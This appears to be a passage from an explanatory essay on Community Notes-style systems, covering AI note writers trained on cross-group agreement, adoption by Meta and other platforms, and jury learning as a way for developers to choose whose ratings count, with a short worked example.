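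The Community Writer also shows how an AI developer can train on cross-group agreement. SpaceXAI trained one of its two writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful, and another model predicts whether a draft will qualify. Unlike fitting a reward model to pooled votes, training on notes that qualified favours text that satisfies both sides. It also reinforces any mistake that both sides accept. If one company's systems write most of the notes, such a mistake could spread further than one volunteer's error would. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

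SpaceXAI publishes these raters' ratings and the scoring code, and established AI writers can see how raters with positions below, near and above zero have responded to their notes. These positions are estimated from past ratings, so they can show whether raters disagree along a consistent line, but not whether the volunteers resemble the public in age, education or party.

Miller and colleagues report that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have copied the approach. Meta has also ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's *Facebook Community Notes* describes a similar rule, which looks for agreement among people who normally disagree and considers only their rating histories. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that some notes on the 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote since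 Meta ended the programme, did something other than check facts. A rule that rewards agreement about helpfulness can't by itself prevent that, because people on both sides may find a comment helpful even if it corrects nothing.

### Choosing a jury

Community Notes infers its groups from the ratings and sets their influence with a fixed formula. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the developer choose whose views count. A model learns from past data to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women. The system selects matching raters, predicts their ratings and combines them.

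In the first example, group A gave notes 2 and 3 a rating of 6, and group B gave them a 3. With those opinions unchanged, a jury with six members from each group would give each note an average of 4.5, just enough for publication. A jury with nine members from group A and three from group B would raise the average to 5.25, while one with nine from group B and three from group A would lower it to 3.75 and keep the notes hidden.

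Choosing a jury for a question of value means choosing whom the system should represent, and jury learning makes that choice visible, as perspectivists would want. On a question of fact, a jury that represents the public will also share its mistakes, so a developer who can check some answers later would do better to pick jurors with a record of accurate answers.

The method also depends on how well the model predicts each juror's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that people's past ratings predicted their judgments much better than their demographic traits did. A seat reserved for a small group is therefore only as reliable as the data from the few members who have already rated many items. Adding more simulated jurors from that group adds no new opinions.
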